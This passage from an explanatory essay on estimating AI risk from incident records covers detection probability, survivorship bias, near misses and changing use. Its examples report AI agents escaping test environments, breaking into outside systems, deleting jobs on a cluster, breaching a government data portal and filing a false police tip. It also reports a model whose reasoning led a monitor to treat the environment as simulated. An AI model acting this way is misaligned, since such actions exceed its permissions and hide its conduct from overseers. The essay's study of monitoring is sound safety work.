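In the running example, an assessor might ask after 100,000 quiet uses how many incidents to expect in the next million. The least favourable prior for that question puts the bad systems at about 10.5 failures per million uses. Such systems would more often have failed already, but one that had not would cause far more harm later. This prior gives the correct worst case of 0.49 expected incidents. An assessor who reuses the earlier prior, with the bad systems just above one failure per million uses, gets 0.18. That calculation is meant to be cautious, but it understates the worst case by a factor of 2.7.

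Missing detail can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when a driverless car should intervene. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. An assessor begins with 90% confidence that it meets a strict accuracy target. After a long run of correct decisions, the assessor has 95% confidence that it meets a somewhat looser limit, but then the monitor fails once.

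A more detailed failure log can leave an assessor less confident. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further correct decisions will restore the 95% confidence. If it also records that the failure was a false alarm, an assessor who has assumed only a minimum total failure rate can never return to 95%. That assumption allows for the possibility that all good monitors fail only by missing hazards. Under this worst-case prior, a good monitor never raises a false alarm, so the least favourable confidence drops to zero permanently.

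Permanent zero confidence after one false alarm seems absurd, but it results partly from how little that assessor was willing to assume. Salako and Muhammad show that a justified minimum rate for each type of failure makes the run required to regain confidence finite again. The comparison also shows how much information the coarse log left out. An AI developer who counts "policy violations" without recording their type could make the same mistake.

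### Expanding use in stages

A developer may only need to show that the next stage of use will probably pass without an accident, rather than prove that the system is safe for its whole working life. Experience from that stage could then justify a larger one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how large each stage can be. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of further use for which the chance of no accident remains above a chosen level.

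In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a prior probability that the system has no faults that could cause this kind of accident. If it does have such faults, the assessor assumes nothing about how often they cause accidents. The worst-case result then depends only on the ratio of future to past use. The table gives the prior probability that each step requires.

| Size of the next stage, relative to all past use | For a 90% chance of no accident | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
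|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| One half | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| One hundred times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who is 82% confident that a system is fault-free can therefore approve a next stage of use as large as the system's whole history, with at least a 95% chance of no accident. For a product whose use doubles every six months, that stage covers the next six months. The method is limited when the next stage is much larger than the system's history, as in the bottom row, because nearly all the confidence then has to come from the prior.

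The total risk can exceed 5% when the step is repeated. If the assessor's initial confidence is 82%, the chance of an accident at some point in the system's life could be as high as 18%. That may be tolerable for a minor accident, but a developer concerned with catastrophes would need confidence close to 100% before the first stage.

A growing fleet also uses up the horizon faster. With a prior of 92%, a fleet of constant size that has run for one year without an accident has a horizon of about five more years. If the manufacturer has been adding vehicles at a steady rate and keeps doing so, the horizon is only about a year and a half. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a fleet starts with five vehicles for two years and then grows by ten a month, which cuts the horizon to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above fifteen months. A slower expansion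 gives people more time to notice a problem and react.

The method requires that the system and its use stay the same, and that early use be representative of later use. A single accident destroys the confidence gained so far. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles with narrow tasks in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine. For cars on public roads, which manufacturers update often, they expect it to work only for short early periods. General-purpose AI models are more like the cars. Nobody could plausibly give such a model an 82% chance of never failing, although a developer might defend a similar figure for one specific harm that the model seems unable to cause.

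### How much asymmetry is too much

Winkler and colleagues object to building any caution into the estimate. They want assessors to be candid by using everything they know and reporting the full range of possible rates, with their probabilities. Decision-makers can then add whatever caution the stakes require. Their main example is the newborn's screening test, where a cautious input made the danger look smaller.

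Nichols and Zeckhauser make a related case about cancer regulation in the United States in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times too high, even though each choice looks prudent by itself. Because the exaggeration differs from one risk to another, regulators may focus on small dangers and neglect larger ones, which raises total risk. An AI developer who inflates the estimate for one threat could likewise take staff away from work on a worse one.

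Their remedy is to measure risk separately from deciding what to do. Of the asymmetries described here, the 905 to 1 ratio belongs in the estimate because it follows from the evidence, while the hundredfold difference in consequences belongs in the decision. An assessor who also raises the estimate because the harm would be terrible counts the severity of the harm twice.

The contrast agent example showed that two honest judgments can lead to 0.022% or 0.13%, depending on a curve that nobody chose for a reason. Conservative inference makes that gap visible. Its answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as assessors justify more of the prior, so the two differ most when assessors know little. But its estimate can also fail to fall as failure-free use accumulates. Bishop and colleagues describe an assessor who can initially defend only the claim that the failure probability is at most one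 in a thousand. A crude version of the method would still predict failures at that rate after a billion uses without one, which they call neither useful nor credible. Assessors can avoid this by gathering other evidence alongside the failure-free record, such as simulations and further verification.

Critics of caution have sometimes persuaded regulators. When the US Environmental Protection Agency began to lower some of its risk estimates, Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, warned against hasty changes and wanted to preserve good science and prudence. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong demand for precaution gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, keeping a filter that blocks legitimate medical research can lead to deaths.

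Mowshowitz argues that if AI developers can never loosen their safety commitments, they have a reason to make them weak from the start. But he wants developers to require much stronger justification for loosening a rule than they do now, especially when a pending release gives them a motive. He also thinks they should sometimes keep a rule that has come to look foolish, even when it puts them at a real disadvantage. Developers could partly address both concerns by deciding, when they adopt a safeguard, how much use without incident and what other evidence would justify removing it.

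## Whether an incident would have been noticed

A developer who plans to drop a safeguard after a set number of uses without a reported incident has to consider that some incidents may have gone unnoticed. The rule of three assumes that nothing went wrong in those uses, so correcting it requires the probability that an incident would have been noticed.

### The rule of three with imperfect detection

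The detection probability, d, is the chance that an incident, if it happened, would come to someone's attention and enter the record. If a system causes incidents at a rate of p per use, they enter the record at a rate of p × d. An empty record after n uses limits only the rate of recorded incidents:

p × d ≤ 3/n

Dividing by d gives the limit on the true rate:

p ≤ 3/(n × d)

| Detection probability | Upper limit after 1 million quiet uses | Quiet uses needed for a limit of 3 per million |
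|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million | 1 million |
| 50% | 6 per million | 2 million |
| 10% | 30 per million | 10 million |
| 1% | 300 per million | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 per million | 1 billion |

At 1% detection the limit is a hundred times weaker, and a million quiet uses are worth no more than 10,000 fully observed ones.

An empty incident record is weaker evidence of safety when incidents are less likely to be detected. Suppose a dangerous system would have caused three incidents by now, on average, and a safe one none. If every incident is detected, an empty record lowers a 10% probability of danger to about 0.6%. If only 10% of incidents are detected, it lowers the probability to 7.6%, and if only 1% are detected, to 9.7%.

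An assessor can't estimate d, the share of incidents that would have been noticed, from an empty record, because a safe system under excellent monitoring and a dangerous system under none would both produce one. If the assessor can't defend a minimum value for d, then 3/(n × d) has no maximum and the bound is unusable. Quoting 3/n instead assumes that d is 100%.

An average value of d can also mislead, because monitoring sometimes fails completely. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the monitoring catches every incident, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it isn't running on the relevant traffic at all. Putting the average of 90% into the formula raises the limit by only a ninth. But a dangerous system would have at least a 10% chance of a clean record, however long the record gets. A clean record alone therefore can't lower a 10% prior probability of danger below about 1.1%. Checking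 that the monitoring is running on the relevant traffic might lower it further.

### Estimating the detection probability

The most direct method is for staff to stage incidents, mix them into ordinary traffic, and count how many are recorded. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, d is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. The weakness is that staged incidents resemble what the staff imagined.

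Real incidents make better test cases, but developers have few of them. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set of classifiers would have blocked two of the three, but with so few incidents, that result is consistent with a true block rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. A new type of offline monitor would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This miss is more informative than the classifiers' score because it identifies a kind of incident that the monitor would probably miss again.

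Reviewers can also read a random sample of the conversations the monitor passed as harmless. Suppose a monitor finds 20 real incidents in a million conversations, and reviewers who read 10,000 of the rest find one more. That suggests the monitor missed about 100 incidents and caught 20 of roughly 120, so d is about 17%. An estimate based on a single find is unreliable, and very rare harms require an enormous sample. Reviewers can do better by sampling only conversations in which the harm could occur. If 20,000 conversations out of a billion involve laboratory biology, reading 3,000 of those is feasible.

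Assessors can also compare two independent reporting channels. If monitoring finds a incidents, users report b, and c appear in both lists, the estimated total is

(a × b) / c

Monitoring found 40 incidents and users reported 30, with 12 on both lists. Monitoring caught 12 of the 30 that users reported, so its detection probability is about 40%, which puts the total at about 100 incidents. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so both channels missed about 42. That estimate is too low if both channels mostly detect the same dramatic events, because the overlap then makes each look more complete than it is.

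Where detection takes several steps, d is the product of their success rates. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of internal traffic samples 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. A filter then removes likely false alarms, and staff read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that it also discarded most of the real cases in two of Anthropic's tests. If a monitor sampled 0.2% of traffic and flagged 90% of the incidents in the sample, and the filter then discarded 60% of those, d would be about 0.07%.

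That figure applies to an incident that consists of a single action. An agent that misbehaves for hours gives the monitor many chances to catch it. If individual responses are sampled at random, the sample has an 18% chance of including at least one of 100 suspicious responses, and an 86% chance of including at least one of 1,000. Anthropic's case against sabotage relies partly on such repetition. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, the company argues that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, that many attempts would be monitored, and that monitors would catch at least one. With a 10% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 22 is about 90%. But this holds only if the monitor's misses are independent. If it misses the first attempt because of a blind spot, it will probably miss the other 21 for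 the same reason.

All of these methods need some incidents, real or staged. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the assessor has to use a value of d estimated from milder events. Investigators might never learn that a model had helped to cause a deadly epidemic, even though the epidemic itself would be noticed. The relevant detection probability in that case is the chance of noticing the preparations.

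### Eleven months without filters or logs

The fullest public example comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic uses outside contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in that period.

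The fault made an incident more likely and also harder to notice, because it switched off the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Staff who checked the flags would have seen none from the contractor platforms. Anthropic's February assessment had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so nobody was estimating d for them either.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period for harmful biological content.

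| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers on purpose | 378 |
| Not explained by either | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered topics with both legitimate and harmful uses.

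How reassuring this is depends on how often the search would have flagged real misuse. If it caught 90% of such conversations, the chance of it missing two out of two would be only 1%. If it caught 10%, the chance of it missing 28 out of 28 would be about 5%. The share of red-teaming sessions that the search flagged gives an estimate of its detection rate, because contractors deliberately wrote harmful requests in those sessions. This estimate is likely to be too high, since someone with a real plan has more reason to disguise a request.

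The sample of 30 is weak evidence that the 378 red-teaming transcripts contained no real misuse. If 34 of them had contained it, a random 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of including none. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in these transcripts, because the red-teamers' job was to ask for dangerous things. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

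Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In its view, significant help with a weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. Mowshowitz is less sure, since a single answer could be enough for someone stuck on one step.

Even so, Anthropic now rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. It explained that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

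That was the right response, even if the gap itself led to no harm. Suppose an assessor believed that a dangerous system would have had a 90% chance of producing a visible incident, and had therefore lowered a 10% risk estimate to 1.1%. The assessor then learns that whole platforms had gone unmonitored and cuts the 90% to 50%. This raises the risk estimate nearly fivefold, to 5.3%, without any new incident, because part of the earlier reduction relied on monitoring that had not happened.

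The length of the gap also matters, because if Anthropic usually found faults like this within a month, one would almost never have gone undiscovered for eleven. If instead discovery takes eleven months on average, new faults arise at a steady rate, and each undiscovered fault is equally likely to be found in any month, about 63% of the faults that arose in the past eleven months would still be undiscovered. One case can't establish the average, but this one makes it hard to believe that such faults are usually found quickly.

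A developer that has not looked for such gaps has less reason to trust its own quiet record, so an outside assessor should discount that record more heavily. Without that discount, the assessment would punish Anthropic for searching, finding a fault and fixing it, while a developer that never searched would keep its good rating. Closing the gap and learning to check for others should also raise Anthropic's d from now on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones, and by mid-August no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

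"Very low" and "low" have no numbers attached, so a reader can't tell from the change of rating whether Anthropic thinks its monitoring misses a tenth more than it had assumed or ten times as much.

### Incidents that came to light late

Several other incidents in 2026 went unrecorded for weeks or months. Anthropic began looking for tests with unintended internet access only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's first search found three incidents but missed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. That break-in was discovered in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

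The company then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first search produced, mainly because the wider search covered far more transcripts. It is still weak evidence of how reliably the search detects incidents, because finding four out of four is compatible with any detection probability above about 47%, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like.

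Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those run by outside partners. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a related process, human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and those environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

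In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. A second agent, which the first had started, deleted a large number of running jobs, and ai.rud.is points out that people found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had quietly copied something instead, the incident might still be unknown.

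People sometimes see an incident without recognising it as one. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. They had had the tip since July, but nothing about a junk message on a public form would have led them to suspect that an AI developer's model had sent it.

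The detection probability also depends on who keeps the record. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it from OpenAI until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. A regulator who reviewed the government's incident record in August would not have counted the breach, even if OpenAI already knew about it.

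### What monitoring of deployed systems still lacks

A developer can search its own logs, but other people hold much of the evidence about a deployed system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the field in 2025 and published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). NIST staff reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies.

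Practitioners said that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure or how. The public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, and "AI incident" has no settled definition, so a system could have a clean record in one database and a poor one in another. There is no central body to report to, and some practitioners did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

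In addition, a developer often does not know how people use its model inside another firm's product unless that firm monitors the use and passes on what it learns. Privacy law and promises to business customers may prevent the firm from doing so. Employers cannot see how employees use AI tools on personal accounts. Human reviewers struggle to keep up when a product spreads quickly, so d may fall as exposure grows.

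One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Strange and dramatic events are therefore much more likely to be detected than dull ones, largely regardless of how much harm they do. Another participant said that people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. This is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to lower a risk estimate, because a count of zero incidents puts no limit on the true rate without an estimate of the detection probability.

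Rao and colleagues aimed to document these problems rather than measure them, so their survey can't provide a value for d. It does suggest that few developers could provide one either.

### Harms that are hard to notice

Detection rates measured on accidents don't carry over to misuse, because people who misuse a model try not to get caught. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the request took the form of routine scientific paperwork. The cases a developer catches come disproportionately from people who hid their purpose badly, so these cases are little evidence of how many others went undetected.

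A patient user can also split a project into requests that are each harmless on their own. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across requests, and ai.rud.is reports that the company caught several real attacks only by looking for such patterns. It cannot do this for customers whose conversations it does not store, nor can it search those conversations later, as it did with the contractor transcripts. Even a 30-day record would cover only part of a weapons project that lasts for months. A model might also behave well only while it is observed.

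Much harm happens where the developer can't see it. A developer may have the full text of a conversation and still not know whether the user followed the advice or whether anyone got hurt. The victim may never learn that a model was involved, and even people who do know may not report it, as happens with injuries from medical devices. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer doesn't even have the conversation.

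Other harms take time to appear, and most of a growing product's use is recent. Suppose that use doubles every six months and that a harm takes six months to surface. Half of all use to date is then too recent to have produced a visible incident, so the upper limit on the rate is twice 3/n. If the harm takes a year to surface, three-quarters of the use is too recent and the limit is four times 3/n. Publication adds a further delay. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse from as early as December 2025. An assessor who relied on published cases in August 2026 would have undercounted misuse in the preceding eight months.

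## How survivorship bias makes a record look safer

Even if someone notices every incident, a record can mislead when it leaves out the systems that failed and the users who left. Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from those that remain. The standard illustration is a study of bomber damage from the Second World War.

### The planes that came back

In the popular story, American officers wanted to armour bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes, and the statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armour, although a colleague later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

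What the memoranda do contain is a way to estimate damage to planes that nobody could inspect. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an invented mission in which 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Suppose that a plane survives each hit with probability q, however many it has already taken, and that every lost plane was shot down. If 68 planes came back with one hit, then about 68/q would have taken exactly one hit had the bullets been harmless. The same reasoning applies to the planes with more hits, and the total has to equal the 160 planes that did not come back untouched:

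68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

This gives a q of about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane 15% of the time. The engines make up 27% of the plane's area but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore

0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269 ≈ 0.61

An engine hit brings a plane down 39% of the time, compared with 5% for a fuselage hit. Yet the returning planes have 78 holes in the fuselage and 39 in the engines.

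Wald needed to know how many planes set out and where bullets would land if none of them did any harm, and he could not learn either from the returning planes. If no returning plane has a hit in the engine, either the enemy never hits engines or engine hits always bring the plane down. An assessor of AI systems likewise needs to know how many deployments began and what each was exposed to.

### Five clean years

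If 1,000 AI systems each have a 10% chance per year of an incident that ends their deployment, about 590 will have no such incident on record after five years. Those systems were no safer than the other 410, and about 59 of them will have one in the sixth year.

Someone who looks only at the survivors sees 2,950 system-years without an incident. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 0.1% per year, a hundredth of the true risk. The rule fails here because a system that had an incident could not be in the sample. Counting every system from the start gives the correct rate of 10% per year, since there were 410 incidents in the 4,095 system-years that the systems started (1,000 in the first year, 900 in the second and so on).

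Real systems differ in risk, so survival does provide some evidence of safety. Suppose half of the 1,000 systems have a yearly risk of 2% and half have 18%. The average is still 10% at the start, but the riskier systems drop out faster.

| Years without an incident | Survivors with 2% risk | Survivors with 18% risk | Average yearly risk of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10% |
| 1 | 490 | 410 | 9.3% |
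| 5 | 452 | 185 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 409 | 69 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 334 | 9 | 2.4% |

After five years the survivors' average risk has fallen by a third, but it is still about 70 times the limit one would calculate from their pooled clean records. How fast it falls depends on how much the systems differed in risk at the start. The assessor can't learn that from the survivors, because their records are all identical.

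After five clean years, the probability that a single system belongs to the risky half falls from 50% to 29%, by the same Bayesian updating as before. But it is a mistake to pool the survivors' years as if nobody had selected those systems by outcome.

### Who drops out of an AI record

Suppose a developer has released ten versions of a model and withdrawn three after serious incidents. The seven still in service have clean records. The withdrawals may matter little to a customer choosing among those seven. But for predicting whether the eleventh version will have a serious fault, the relevant record is all ten versions, three of which had serious incidents.

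Patched faults disappear from the comparison in the same way. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, still treated them as evidence of risk. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half, and engineers had apparently solved many of the problems. Because new problems had kept appearing, Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds of running per mission, that is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, compared with the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's management claimed.

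A record can also look safer because users who have incidents stop using the system. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 100 do a kind of work that has a 50% chance each month of triggering a damaging fault. Each of them leaves after their first incident, and the other 900 never meet the fault. In the first month, 5% of users have an incident. By the sixth month, only about three of the vulnerable users remain and the rate is below 0.2%, although the system hasn't changed. If the developer then sells the same system to 1,000 similar new users, the rate among them will start at 5% again.

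Drug-safety researchers call this bias the depletion of susceptibles. Patients who are prone to a side effect tend to suffer it early and stop taking the drug, so a study of long-term users consists mostly of people who tolerate it. Ray (2003), in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, recommended following patients from their first dose instead. An AI developer can do the same by reporting incident rates according to how long each customer has used the product.

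Selective publication can also make a record look safer. Suppose 20 companies each deploy an AI agent with a 50% chance of a serious incident in its first year, and only those with a clean year publish their results. Readers will see about ten reports, all with zero incidents. The exact form of the rule of three, applied to those ten reports, gives a 95% upper limit of 26%, about half the true risk.

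Selection can also happen inside one organisation. When NASA set a running limit for the shuttle's turbine blades, officials defended it by citing a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Feynman pointed out that two other turbines, run for at least as long, had 17 cracked blades between them.

### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, largely by chance. It stays in the record, often as a success. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas inside their joints. According to the American Institute of Physics, two NASA engineers urged a redesign of the seals in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight. Before the Challenger disaster, gas eroded the seals on several flights without causing a disaster.

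Officials took these flights as evidence that erosion was tolerable. They claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion on one flight had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in tests a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why erosion varied between flights, so it might be three times as deep on the next one.

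The flight record itself was weak evidence about the shuttle's risk. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The first 24 missions had all returned. The chance of that was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. The erosion was much stronger evidence, but it was evidence of danger, and the managers counted it as evidence of safety.

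On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, urged NASA to wait for warmer weather. The discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather and showed no obvious pattern. The commission's main report later added the flights without damage. All four of the coldest flights had seal damage, compared with three of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden the danger of cold weather, just as leaving out failures can hide a danger.

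In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers followed the proper procedures each time, judged the latest damage acceptable and so widened what counted as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule. Her explanation is more worrying than misconduct because the same thing could happen to a conscientious safety team.

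The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 after foam debris struck it during launch. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches. The article also describes a study of problems on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over other goals. A fall in reported near misses may therefore mean people have stopped recognising them.

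Experiments suggest that the error does not depend on NASA's culture. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A developer could therefore leave the risk estimate in its report unchanged and still become more willing to drop a safeguard.

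Experts also seem to take fewer precautions after a lucky escape. In a study described by Newswise, a press-release service, both specialists in risk and natural disasters and members of the public chose less flood insurance if they had escaped flood damage by luck than if they had not. How the event is described matters more than expertise. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, and more precautions after those they saw as disasters that almost happened. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that near misses without visible damage made people more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

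These experiments tested individual judgment, which an AI developer's review procedures might correct, but NASA had review procedures too. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies give agents more access and less supervision because nothing has gone badly wrong so far, although the agents still can't reliably resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Anthropic had a near miss of this kind when its contractor traffic went eleven months without working filters, but the company raised its risk rating instead of counting the episode as a success for its other precautions.

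Near misses can also support a low estimate if someone knows why they stopped short of disaster. Suppose an agent has ten near misses and no disasters in 10,000 tasks. The rule of three alone gives an upper limit of 3 disasters per 10,000 tasks. If engineers can show that a separate safeguard keeps 99% of near misses from becoming disasters, the expected rate is only 0.1 per 10,000. If they know only that all ten ended harmlessly, up to 26% of near misses could still become disasters. The upper limit is then about 2.6 per 10,000, only slightly lower than the rule of three gives.

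### Harms that would leave no observers

Some disasters would remove everyone who could record them. However high the risk of human extinction has been, anyone who looks for past human extinctions will find none. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate the frequency of such catastrophes. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and Q the chance that a catastrophe leaves no observers. Among histories that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in the record is

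P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 10% chance of a catastrophe (P), and each catastrophe has a 90% chance of leaving no observers (Q), then on average 100 planets suffer a catastrophe and 90 of those lose all their observers. Of the 910 planets that still have observers, only ten, or 1.1%, have a catastrophe in their record. The true frequency is about nine times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as Q approaches 100%.

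Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that survivorship biases estimates from the historical record. The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Suppose a world was either safe or had a 10% chance of extinction. An outside astronomer who saw people still living there would calculate that their survival was 0.9 times as likely in the risky case as in the safe one, which slightly favours safety. If the inhabitants use the same ratio, it makes no difference that they could not have observed their own extinction. But if they take their existence for granted, a clean record is certain in both cases, and they learn nothing from it.

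An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports counting survival as evidence of lower risk. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that in a universe with many inhabited planets, some would have survivors whether the risk was high or low. Whether being among the survivors is then evidence of lower risk depends on how to reason about one's own place in the world, and philosophers disagree about that.

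Whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference to AI risk assessment. In the earlier example of a system that might carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, a clean year lowered the assessor's estimate only from 10% to 9.9%. If the catastrophe were extinction and survival did not count as evidence, the estimate would stay at 10%. The anthropic shadow also applies only to harms that would leave nobody to record them, so it would not apply to a catastrophe that killed a million people.

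### Following the whole starting group

Researchers can avoid ordinary survivorship bias by defining the full starting group before they know the results, and then finding out what happened to every member. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer whose work Feynman drew on, came close to doing this with solid-fuel rockets. He counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman left out the early failures of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials set the figures aside because those rockets had not carried people.

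For an AI developer, the group would include every version it released and every customer who began using one, each with a start date, an end date and a reason for leaving. A version withdrawn after an incident counts as a failure, while one retired for commercial reasons unrelated to its risk contributes its exposure up to the day it was retired. If managers retired a version because they expected trouble, treating the retirement as unrelated to risk brings the bias back. Outside assessors also need the list of versions and trials from the start, to tell when a company has published only the good results.

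Some customers will leave without explanation, and the developer has to ask them why. Suppose 1,000 businesses start using an agent, and after a year 700 remain, none of which has had a serious incident. Applied to those 700, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the share of businesses that have a serious incident in a year. The developer then contacts a random 100 of the 300 that left and learns that six left after a serious incident. That implies about 18 of the 300 did, or 1.8% of the original 1,000, which is more than four times the upper limit.

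## When the system, its use or its safeguards change

Even a record that follows every user from the start describes only the system they used and what they did with it. A system's operational profile is the mix of tasks, users and conditions in which it runs. The usual statistical methods assume that the probability of failure will stay the same as it was while the record accumulated. People who apply these methods strictly therefore discard the record after any change to the system or its use, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle* (2022). Under that rule, few AI products would ever have a long record. But ignoring changes can produce large errors, even when only the mix of tasks has changed.

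### Ten million coding requests and ten thousand in biology

Suppose a model has handled 10 million coding requests and 10,000 biology requests without an incident. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its incident rate is about 3 in 10 million. That limit no longer applies if half of next year's requests concern biology, even if the model stays the same. At worst, all the risk is in biology, where the limit based on 10,000 requests is 3 in 10,000. The limit on the overall rate is then 1.5 in 10,000, about 500 times the old one.

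More generally, if a type of task will make up a share w of future use, and the record contains n clean uses of that type, the limit is

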